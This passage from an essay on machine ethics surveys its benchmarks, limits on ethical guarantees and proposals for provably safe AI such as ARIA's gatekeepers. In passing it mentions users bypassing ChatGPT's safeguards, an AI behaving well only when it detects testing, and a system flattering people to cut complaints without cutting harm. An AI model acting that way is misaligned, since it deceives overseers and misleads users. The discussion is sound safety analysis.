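This last difficulty is probably less serious than it sounds. Dennis and colleagues themselves complain that the field has concentrated on dilemmas and neglected basic competence, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its work to stop a child falling down the stairs, where nobody disagrees about the right answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted that experts and the public largely agree about ordinary conduct, and that extreme dilemmas are very rare. A benchmark could start with ordinary cases. The differences in input seem the bigger obstacle, because they would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics.

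Language models avoid much of that problem, since they all accept text, and researchers have built many benchmarks for them. One contains 709 fables and short stories, each paired with its moral, and another has 1,360 everyday dilemmas. But a company can change a model without changing its name, so a score may be out of date within weeks. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings of every test and repeating it later to measure how much the answers have changed. Another risk is that a model may have read the fables and their morals during training.

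### Why so few claims were refuted

Later researchers rarely overturned the field's claims, even though the evidence for them was modest. This supports the claims less than it may appear to.

Hardly any of the machines left the laboratory, so their assumptions were not tested against forgotten records, worn parts and unexpected behaviour. Delphi was an exception. Its creators let anyone type in a question, and people soon found its answer about genocide, which makes it plausible that wider use would have tested the other machines too. The public had no similar chance to try out a care robot or an ethical governor.

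Few researchers repeated one another's work. Critics such as Sharkey and Matthias based their arguments against the ethical governor on what its designers had written. They could challenge the designers' assumptions this way, but they could not find cases where the program failed to do what the designers said it did. Finding such cases requires running the program, which is difficult without the code.

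The field also had no agreement on what result would count as failure. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no standard tasks and no consensus about what the correct output would be. Without these, it is hard to say whether a robot that hesitates until it can save neither human is an ethical failure or an interesting finding about dilemmas. The same applies to a program that agrees with ethicists in most cases but not all. In medicine, researchers usually have to state before a trial what result they are looking for, which makes it harder to treat every outcome as progress.

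Careful wording made some claims even harder to refute. If researchers prove that an agent chooses the best plan according to its beliefs, an accident caused by a false belief does not contradict the proof. We can therefore infer little from the lack of refutations about how often such an agent would hurt somebody.

Most of the clearest failures in this history were reported by the people who built the systems. Winfield's team added the second proxy human to an experiment that had worked perfectly, and Dennis and Fisher published the case of the house that did not evacuate its occupants. Researchers who report such failures deserve more trust than those who stop after a successful demonstration, but a field shouldn't have to rely on researchers to refute their own claims.

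### A field of separate groups

Tolmeijer and colleagues offered a sociological explanation for some of this. They used Whitley's scheme, which describes a research field by how uncertain its work is and how much its members depend on one another. They rated machine ethics as highly uncertain, both because researchers use different methods and interpret the results differently and because they disagree about which problems matter. This disagreement makes researchers depend heavily on their peers for validation and reputation. They depend less on shared resources, since anyone with a computer can contribute.

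In Whitley's terms, this makes the field a "polycentric oligarchy", in which several independent groups confirm each other's assumptions and have little contact with groups that hold very different views. Tolmeijer and colleagues identified three such groups. One works on norms among many agents, one translates ethical theories into logic, and one uses machine learning.

This could protect a claim from criticism. A logician reviewing another logician's paper is likely to accept that people can write down the relevant facts as formulas, and someone who trains learning agents is likely to accept that a reward can represent a value. Each might criticise the other's assumption more than their own. However, the survey offers little evidence for the three groups. Its authors wrote that the groups could be detected "at first glance" and named two or three papers from each, but did not measure who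 cites or reviews whom.

The history of the consequence engine is a contrasting case that supports the same idea. Verification specialists worked with the roboticist who had built the machine, and his laboratory results showed how little their model resembled the real arena. The specialists and the roboticist would probably not have discovered this separately.

A similar gap now separates machine ethics from research on language models. According to Dennis and colleagues, researchers who test language models have produced many benchmarks but paid little attention to which features of a case ought to matter. Researchers who build logic-based agents have studied how to rank values and theories, but they have no real way to compare their systems.

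Claims can also become stronger when one author describes another's work. Arkin described his work as "baby-steps". In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur wrote that constraints like Arkin's were used so that people could be "guaranteed that robots will always obey the Laws Of War". Read alone, that sentence suggests a guarantee that Arkin never gave, but a few lines later Nallur added that no known ethical governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate, which the laws of war require.

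Some researchers are trying to bring the groups together. Yamakawa and colleagues believed that a January 2026 workshop in Singapore was the first international workshop to connect formal methods with the study of ethics that emerges among AI systems. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* presents the two approaches as complementary.

More contact should help, but this combination makes it even harder to agree on what counts as failure. A formal method at least has a specification that a machine can violate. If norms develop among AI systems, observers can describe them accurately and still not know whether they are acceptable. The emergent approach includes a separate branch on how to evaluate the ethics that emerges, and the usefulness of the approach will depend heavily on what that branch produces.

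### In defence of prototypes

Early prototypes are built to find out whether something is possible at all, so it would be unfair to judge all this work as if it were meant for hospitals or battlefields. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that an informal evaluation can be justified when researchers are mainly developing a theory, and when it is unclear what a proper test would be. Most of the teams were also small, and a trial of an untested machine with real patients would have been expensive and perhaps unethical.

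This is a good defence of papers that claimed only feasibility. Four training cases were enough to show that a program can learn an ethical principle from examples, and two simulated missions that a program can apply rules of war to the facts it receives. It is a weaker defence of the Andersons' statement that their test "verified" the principles it covered, or of the Rensselaer group's plan to put its controls into guns based on two simulations. Claims of that kind need tests that other people design, on cases the builders have not seen, with criteria for failure agreed beforehand.

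## Are there limits that no design could overcome?

Better tests would show how often an ethical machine fails, but some critics argue that no machine could come with a guarantee of ethical behaviour, however well people built and tested it. They appeal to the theory of computation, the gap between proofs and physical machines, or the nature of ethics. Several of their arguments are correct, but most rule out only guarantees that are stronger than a carefully worded one.

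### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for a case in which a robot has two choices, one of them clearly right, and provably can't always tell which. They began with variants of the trolley problem that a person couldn't solve either. In one, a villain is trying to switch a trolley towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot would injure her for nothing, but you don't know that.

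In their last case, the robot has all the relevant information. The villain, who says she has reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch. The robot has all the source code, and nothing depends on chance. It must detain her until it has worked out whether the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working. It should release her if the software would never do so, and keep her in custody otherwise.

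The proof that no robot can always get this right uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

1. Suppose a program *H* could always solve this problem. Given any program *B* and input *y*, it correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. We can then use *H* to write a program *D*. Given a program *B*, *D* asks *H* whether *B* stops when its input is its own code. If the answer is "stops", *D* enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", *D* stops.
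3. Now give *D* its own code. If *D* stops, *H* must have answered "runs forever", which was wrong. If *D* runs forever, *H* must have answered "stops", which was also wrong. So *H* cannot exist.
4. To apply this to the railway, take any *B* and *y* and write the following switch software. When it receives a signal *n* characters long, it simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*. If *B* stops within those steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise it sends the train the safe way.
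5. This software is dangerous for some signal exactly when *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Accepting only fast programs would not help, because the software in step 4 always responds quickly. The robot could eventually catch every guilty engineer by trying one signal after another until a train went the wrong way. But a robot that never releases a guilty engineer must hold some innocent ones forever.

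Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalls being told several times that the halting problem proves "you can't prove software is correct". It doesn't. The theorem says that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but engineers need not accept every program. They can write one that is easy to prove safe. For example, the switch software could end with this step:

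*If the chosen track is closed, choose the safe track instead.*

The software then never selects a closed track, whatever the rest of the code calculates, as long as its list of closed tracks is accurate and nothing bypasses the last step. The proof has only two cases and holds even if the rest of the code is too hard to analyse. If that code might never finish running, the designers can add a time limit after which the switch defaults to the safe track.

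Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The search for a proof may never end, but a computer can check a finished proof in finite time. The robot could therefore release the engineer as soon as she supplied a valid proof, and an honest engineer could write her software with that proof in mind. An engineer whose software was correct but unproven would stay in custody. This would be unjust to her, although it is sensible to reject railway software that lacks a proof.

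They also acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They worry that a government whose autonomous weapons broke the laws of war might cite the theorem as an excuse and call the crime "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". They would prefer that nobody developed such weapons.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) revives the argument in a broader form, on the grounds that a machine can't determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. This is true of some problems, but a robot doesn't need to know. It can search for half a second and then, if it has found no solution, fall back on the action its designers chose as the safest, and a proof can cover that fallback.

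Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so checking a real machine this way would usually take too long.

### When the best answer takes too long

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation ethical choices require. Suppose an agent aims for the best outcome and can look up the exact value of any plan. Choosing the best of *n* single actions takes only *n* look-ups. But actions affect one another, so a plan's value may differ from the sum of its actions' values and can depend on their order. For example, moving an accident victim before checking for a spinal injury is worse than checking first.

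If the agent can perform each action at most once, the number of plans grows as follows. The times assume a million look-ups a second.

| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters | Time to check every ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 3.6 trillion | 41 days |
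| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion | 210,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would still need 210 years for 20 actions. Limiting the length of the plans helps far more, but even short plans can be too many for a robot that must act quickly. Winfield's robots at Bristol compared only single actions, so they never evaluated stopping first one person and then the other. With 30 actions there are 900 plans of one or two steps. The consequence engine usually ran 30 simulations every half second, so checking all the plans would take 15 seconds even if two steps took no longer to simulate than one, and by then both people could have fallen into the hole.

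Real agents also have to predict what their actions will cause. Calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes, whether exactly or approximately, is intractable, meaning that the time needed can grow far faster than the network. Some logics are worse because they are undecidable, meaning that no theorem prover can settle every question in them. Stenseke lists the deontic logic of "seeing to it that" as undecidable, and the logic in Bringsjord's hospital example belongs to that family. A robot that relies on an undecidable logic will always need something like the 2006 rule that it stops and asks people when the prover cannot settle a question.

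Learning from examples can replace some of this computation, but it has a limit of its own. Suppose a program picks a rule from |*H*| candidates, one of which is always right, by finding one that fits all its training examples. To be confident that the chosen rule has an error rate of at most *ε*, with a probability *δ* of being wrong about this, it needs about

*n* = (1/*ε*) × ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

examples. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,700 examples, compared with the 300 or so needed to test a single finished rule. These too have to be a random sample of the cases the machine will face. More examples reduce *ε* but never bring it to zero, so this kind of evidence can support "rarely" but not "never".

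Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is convincing if a perfect machine is one that always finds the best action. Most of the results concern the worst case, though, and Stenseke notes that small computational problems may be manageable in practice. Many of the results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check), which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

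A guarantee need not promise the best action. The painkiller robot, for example, only has to do one addition and one comparison before each dose. Stenseke agrees that following rules takes little computation but says somebody still has to find good rules, which can be as hard as the original problem. Similarly, a program can calculate probabilities quickly if its designers restrict it to simple networks of causes, but the real causes may not fit one. Both shortcuts make the computation easier but leave designers with the difficulty of specifying good rules or modelling the world accurately.

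### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988) that using verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn only from experience how a physical process will behave. For example, the chip can overheat even if the program has been proved to add correctly.

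The article made some computer scientists furious. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter with ten signatories, called it an attack on "a parody of both the intent and the practice of formal verification" and said researchers had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that famous computer scientists had written as if that were the aim. He argued that conclusive ("absolute") verification doesn't apply to physical systems, which allow only inconclusive ("relative") verification.

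If Fetzer meant that nobody can verify any real program, the claim is easy to refute. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that a specification may be trivially true, such as "the switch either moves or does not move", in which case a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. This is a fair logical point, but such a guarantee would be of no practical use to a railway.

Bringsjord, whose own research programme depends on proof, published a defence of program verification in 2015. He accepted Fetzer's point that physical causes are messy and unreliable, but argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself. Anyone who checks Fetzer's argument must use a brain, which is also a physical system that can go wrong. If the possibility of physical error makes it impossible to verify a program, it should also make it impossible to verify Fetzer's argument.

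This is a good reply to anyone who says that verification is impossible, but it does little to help a hospital estimate how often its robot's pump will fail. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the more practical answer that all applied mathematics is about models, and that Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary.

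Paulson's example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the system's speed and whether its interface is what they intended. The bugs people find in verified systems tend to be in the unverified parts. Testing alone would not be enough either, because software can fail in ways that tests would never reveal. Paulson compares such software to a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

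### The chip that was proved correct

Both Fetzer and the ten signatories recommended the work of Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge who had worked on proofs about a real microprocessor, VIPER. Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed the chip for uses in which a failure could kill people. They kept it simple so that its design could be verified, and they described it at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the circuit. The plan was to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above.

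Cohn completed the proof for the first step down from the top but only part of it for the next. In a 1989 paper, she criticised claims that exaggerated how much of such a chip had been verified. VIPER's promoters nevertheless advertised its design as proved correct.

Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the chip, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, which the ministry contested. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described the dispute that year in *The fangs of the VIPER*, published in *Nature*, citing Cohn's reports and a later review whose title refers only to the chip's "partial verification". In Parliament, the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter, and the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, 1991). Charter went bankrupt before the case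 came to court, so no judge ruled on whether the ministry had a proof.

VIPER is often mentioned alongside Fetzer's article, but the claim that the chip had been proved correct was doubtful even if we ignore overheating and faulty wiring. The chain of proofs stopped before it reached the circuit, so the mathematics itself was incomplete. More work could have completed the chain, but it still wouldn't have proved that a particular chip had no manufacturing defects.

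### What matters, and who decides

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage applied several of these concerns to ethical machines. He thought machine ethics might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

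The frame problem arises from the complexity of the world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original version in 1969 as a problem in logic. A program that reasons about an action needs information about what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, a dose of painkiller raises the total a patient has received but does not change her name or move her bed. With 20 actions and 1,000 facts, listing separately every fact that each action leaves unchanged takes almost 20,000 statements. Logicians have largely solved this version with a default rule that nothing changes without a stated cause.

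Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a machine can know which facts matter. Suppose a patient tells the painkiller robot that she has a cold and has been taking something for it from her handbag. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so she may already be close to the limit. The robot's record of its own doses is perfect, but nothing in its rule connects a remark about a cold to the total. The designers could add a question about cold remedies, but they couldn't be sure they had thought of every fact that might matter.

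A current language model would very probably make the connection, so this problem is much less severe than it was in 2014. There is still no proof that a model will always make such connections, because nobody can list all the facts that might matter and check that the model notices each one.

Moral disagreement raises a different difficulty, since even a machine with all the relevant facts would need a standard to judge them by. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks at home tries to escape from a violent partner, and the car won't start. The rule is reasonable and the sensor is accurate, yet the result may be terrible. In another example, an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether a good robot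 would bring it.

Several machine ethicists replied that people don't wait for agreement before they act. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely wrote that it would be unreasonable to make machines wait for principles that are definitely correct, since nobody requires this of humans. Alejandro Rosas added that few people would dismiss human rights as a fiction, so we already share a minimum of moral knowledge to start from. Formosa and Ryan likewise observed that all plausible ethical theories condemn killing people for fun, and that the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics have broad support.

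These replies are a convincing defence of building something, but they offer less support for a guarantee, because people who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about whether a robot should fetch the wine. A manufacturer can still guarantee that a robot follows a particular care home's code, and disagreement elsewhere does not weaken the proof that it does. But the manufacturer should name the code and say who chose it, instead of promising that the robot is ethical.

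### Principle and practice

The table lists the different conditions of a guarantee that each of these arguments challenges. It also separates limits that apply to any design from problems that people can reduce.

| Argument | Condition attacked | Limit in principle | What people can do in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecidability | specification | no machine can correctly judge every possible program | accept only programs that come with a proof |
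| complexity | specification, model | no known method always finds the best plan in a reasonable time | limit the options, or promise less than the best |
| proof and the physical world | model, enforcement | no proof shows that a physical part will work | test parts, measure failure rates and add backups |
| frame problem | inputs, model | no list of relevant facts is certain to be complete | restrict the setting, and stop when something unfamiliar happens |
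| moral disagreement | specification | no detailed code will satisfy everyone | name the code and who chose it |

Most of the failures reported in ethical machines had little to do with limits that no design could overcome. The Bristol robot's dithering and the smart home's failure to evacuate its occupants were design problems, and a better theory of computation would not have prevented them.

The general arguments also apply least to enforcement. No logical limit prevents designers from building a check that every command must pass, although its physical parts can fail and people can tamper with them. This helps explain why the ethical governor and similar components are attractive.

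### Should anyone build moral machines at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider the limits of a guarantee less important than whether anyone needs a machine that reasons about ethics. They examined six reasons that machine ethicists had given for building one and found none good enough. The reasons were that such machines are inevitable and that they would prevent harm, earn public trust, resist misuse, reason better than people and teach us about morality.

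Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to a human operator, who makes the decision. A therapy dog in a care home needs training but not ethical reasoning. People normally make dangerous machines safer by adding a guard or restricting where they can be used, as when they put covers on lawnmowers and keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore want engineers to build "safe robots" and call them that. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues.

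They also noticed a tension between two reasons machine ethicists give for building moral machines. One is that robots need ethics because nobody can predict what such complex machines will do, and the other is that ethics will make the public trust them. It is hard to see why people should trust a machine whose behaviour is unpredictable. A machine ethicist could answer that the ethical component, such as Arkin's governor, is meant to make the machine more predictable.

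The published replies mostly dispute how far simple safety measures can go. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Ben Byford wrote that in many areas, such as driving, decisions come too fast for a human to make. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson said they had never claimed that machines should make every ethical decision, and they recommended keeping people involved where the ethics is disputed. But they thought autonomous machines would inevitably do things that matter ethically, whether or not anyone gave them principles.

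Formosa and Ryan interpret the demand for safe robots as a demand for only what Moor called implicit ethical agents. They also reject the argument that moral machines are impossible because nobody can define ethics in computational form. They point out that nobody could write down how to play Go like an expert either, yet programs learned to do it. The comparison is a good reason to expect capable machines, but it doesn't show that their behaviour can be guaranteed. A game of Go has a clear winner, and a program can become stronger than any human player without anyone proving that it will win its next game.

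The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Dennis and Slavkovik, who work on explicit ethical agents, also prefer implicit ones where possible. An implicit design is clearly enough for a lawnmower, but probably not for a robot that lives with a confused and lonely patient. The proposed moratorium would have stopped little so far, since ethical robots have hardly been used outside the laboratory.

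## Do newer proposals for provably safe AI close the gaps?

Researchers outside machine ethics have revived the idea of proof for the most capable AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks, so that it provably meets requirements people have specified. They call this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI".

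Like Bringsjord's group in 2006, Tegmark and Omohundro would let a machine act only with a proof. Bringsjord's robot had to do its own reasoning in logic, but Tegmark and Omohundro would accept an AI whose workings nobody understands, provided it supplies a safety proof for every action it recommends. The people who define its "guardrails" would do the ethical thinking in advance, so the AI would not need ethical principles of its own. In Moor's terms, it would be an implicit ethical agent.

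### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines this proposal and several similar ones into a framework with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model, either by proving it or by putting a limit on the probability of failure. A proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people don't have to trust whatever produced it.

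Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. They point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. They also worry that an AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
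|---|---|---|---|
| world model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

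"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier strong enough only from level 8 upwards. But a high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. If the specification is an English sentence that a black-box AI interprets (level 2), even a flawless proof is only as good as that AI's interpretation.

### A tank that never overflows

An invented example shows how the parts work together. In a chemical plant, a neural network controls the drain of a tank. The water level, *h*, must stay between 1 and 9 metres, because the tank overflows above that range and a pump runs dry below it. Incoming water raises the level by an unpredictable amount, *w*, of at most 0.3 metres a minute. The network can lower it by any amount, *u*, from 0 to 0.5 metres a minute. After a minute the level is

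*h* + *w* − *u*

A gatekeeper stands between the network and the drain. It can't predict the inflow, so it accepts the network's choice only if the level would stay in range with both the most and the least water coming in:

*h* + 0.3 − *u* ≤ 9 and *h* − *u* ≥ 1

If the choice fails, a backup controller takes over. It closes the drain when the level *h* is 8.7 metres or lower, and otherwise drains *h* − 8.7 metres. This setting always passes both tests, so a tank that starts in the safe range stays there for ever. The proof doesn't depend on how the network makes its choices. On the scale above, the specification is at level 3 and the verifier at level 10.

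All four conditions for a guarantee are still there:

| Condition | Assumption about the tank | How it could fail | What the new proposals add |
|---|---|---|---|
| true inputs | the gauge shows the real level | the gauge sticks at 5 metres while the tank fills | a monitor that compares readings with the model |
| accurate model | the inflow never exceeds 0.3 | a burst pipe brings in 0.6, more than the drain can remove | explicit estimates of how wrong the model may be |
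| right specification | people care only about the level | the drain empties polluted water into a river | a specification that outsiders can read and challenge |
| enforcement | every setting passes the gatekeeper | an intruder reaches the valve through a maintenance link | hardware designed to reveal tampering |

These additions are useful but incomplete. The monitor can detect a stuck gauge while the drain is lowering the level by 0.4 metres a minute, because the reading should fall. When the drain is closed, a stuck gauge gives the same constant reading that the model would predict if no water were coming in, so the monitor does not detect the fault.

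Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of a wrong inflow limit is one in a million each minute. The guarantee is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. But daily renewal would not improve the figure for the year unless somebody also checked each day that the inflow limit was still right.

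### Specifying harm

The tank is an easy case because its safety depends on a single number. Tegmark's demonstration of a verified neural network was also an easy case. His talk *Provably Safe AI* described a network that had learned to add. Software turned what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. He called this a toy example, but he also used it to defend a law that would ban AGI without quantitative safety limits, similar to the laws on selling medicines. Everyone agrees on what it means to add correctly, so the example shows little about how hard it would be to specify safety for an AGI.

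Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints. However, a powerful system might reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by flattering people.

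One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". This requirement is close to Asimov's First Law, and harm still needs a formal definition.

Proponents reply that most approaches to AI safety need a precise statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty of writing one isn't specific to theirs. This is a fair answer to rivals who also promise a guarantee, but it is less persuasive against people who only want to make harm rarer, because testers can recognise many harmful answers without being able to define harm.

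### Modelling the world

Other critics focus on the world model. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to support strong guarantees.

The wording of a biological safety guarantee affects both how hard it is to prove and how much it rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that refuses to make any DNA sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen. Its world model would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that this kind of biological modelling would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.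 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a more modest machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. If that means sequences on a fixed list, the proof is easy and needs hardly any biology, but the machine might still make a slightly altered version of a listed sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
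- An AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case the world must be predictable enough to model.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last reply is the best, because an inspector can question an explicit assumption, such as the limit of 0.3 on the inflow. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI needs only one working plan to cause a disaster, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. An AI might also predict the world well without giving people a model they can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour.

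They deal with human behaviour by requiring safety for a range of things that people might do, without predicting which they will do. This is sound, but it can make a machine useless. A household robot that has to be safe whatever the people around it do may never be allowed to carry a pan of hot soup.

### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, originally directed by David Dalrymple, has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. In an early call for proposals, ARIA described its goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that identifies and reduces the safety risks of other AI agents. One strand would develop the mathematical tools, another would spend £18 million on training AI to use them, and a third would try out the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.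 Nine teams received funding for the third strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. But AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand shortly before applications closed. He explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He now expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to produce to arrive without it, and he thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

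The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for the original plan, because a gatekeeper cannot protect against a dangerous model that people can use without it. The condition that nothing bypasses the check must therefore hold across a whole society as well as within a single machine.

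Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware.

By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a further call on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break what they build, a test that few machine ethics projects ever had.

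Good evidence suggests that this can work on a smaller scale. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. It is also easier to prove things about software than about ethics, because a requirement such as "only someone with the right key can read this message" is fairly easy to write down. But the proofs depend on a model of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them.

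The original aim has progressed less. ARIA's *Funded projects* page from September 2026 lists many theoretical projects, some finished and some active, meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's plan keeps certified controllers for physical systems as a later goal. These would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much like those of the tank. Neither the plan nor the programme's main page reports a gatekeeper in charge of a real plant.

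### Raising a model on formal rules

*Formal Raising* (October 2026) returns to explicitly ethical rules. It builds on model raising, the idea that an AI should learn values from the start of training instead of having them added afterwards. The paper proposes writing some of those values as formal properties and using them throughout training and when the finished system chooses its actions.

The part that exists is a short program in C. Each possible action comes with a list of the properties it violates, and each property has a priority. Protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions from the highest priority downwards and prefers the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. Some properties, such as non-discrimination, can be strict, meaning that the program rules out any action that violates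 them if an alternative doesn't.

In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying would violate only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie without needing a special exception for attackers. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that it can't decide, which is more honest than choosing at random.

As with most earlier ethical machines, people have to enter the morally relevant facts by hand. Each fact is entered as true or false, which loses a lot of information. Suppose telling the truth would endanger a thousand people and lying would endanger one. Both actions violate the properties on life and harm, so the program moves to the lower-ranked property of truthfulness and tells the truth. *Formal Raising* suggests that later versions could include degrees of risk, which would help here.

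The paper proposes training a model by turning the program's verdicts into examples, using them as feedback and asking a human teacher about undecided cases, but it doesn't report having done so. It warns against treating the properties as "another post-hoc governor", but the part built so far is a check on proposed actions. It also says that verifying the inner workings of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current methods. Even if the training worked, a model that learned from verified examples could still misjudge a new case.

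### Proofs in days

Finding proofs used to take so much effort that it was a major obstacle, and in 2006 anyone who wanted a robot to reason in an expressive logic already had to worry about speed. AI has since removed much of that effort. In 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof came to 13 million lines in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

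The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, was a much larger job. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by Axiom staff produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

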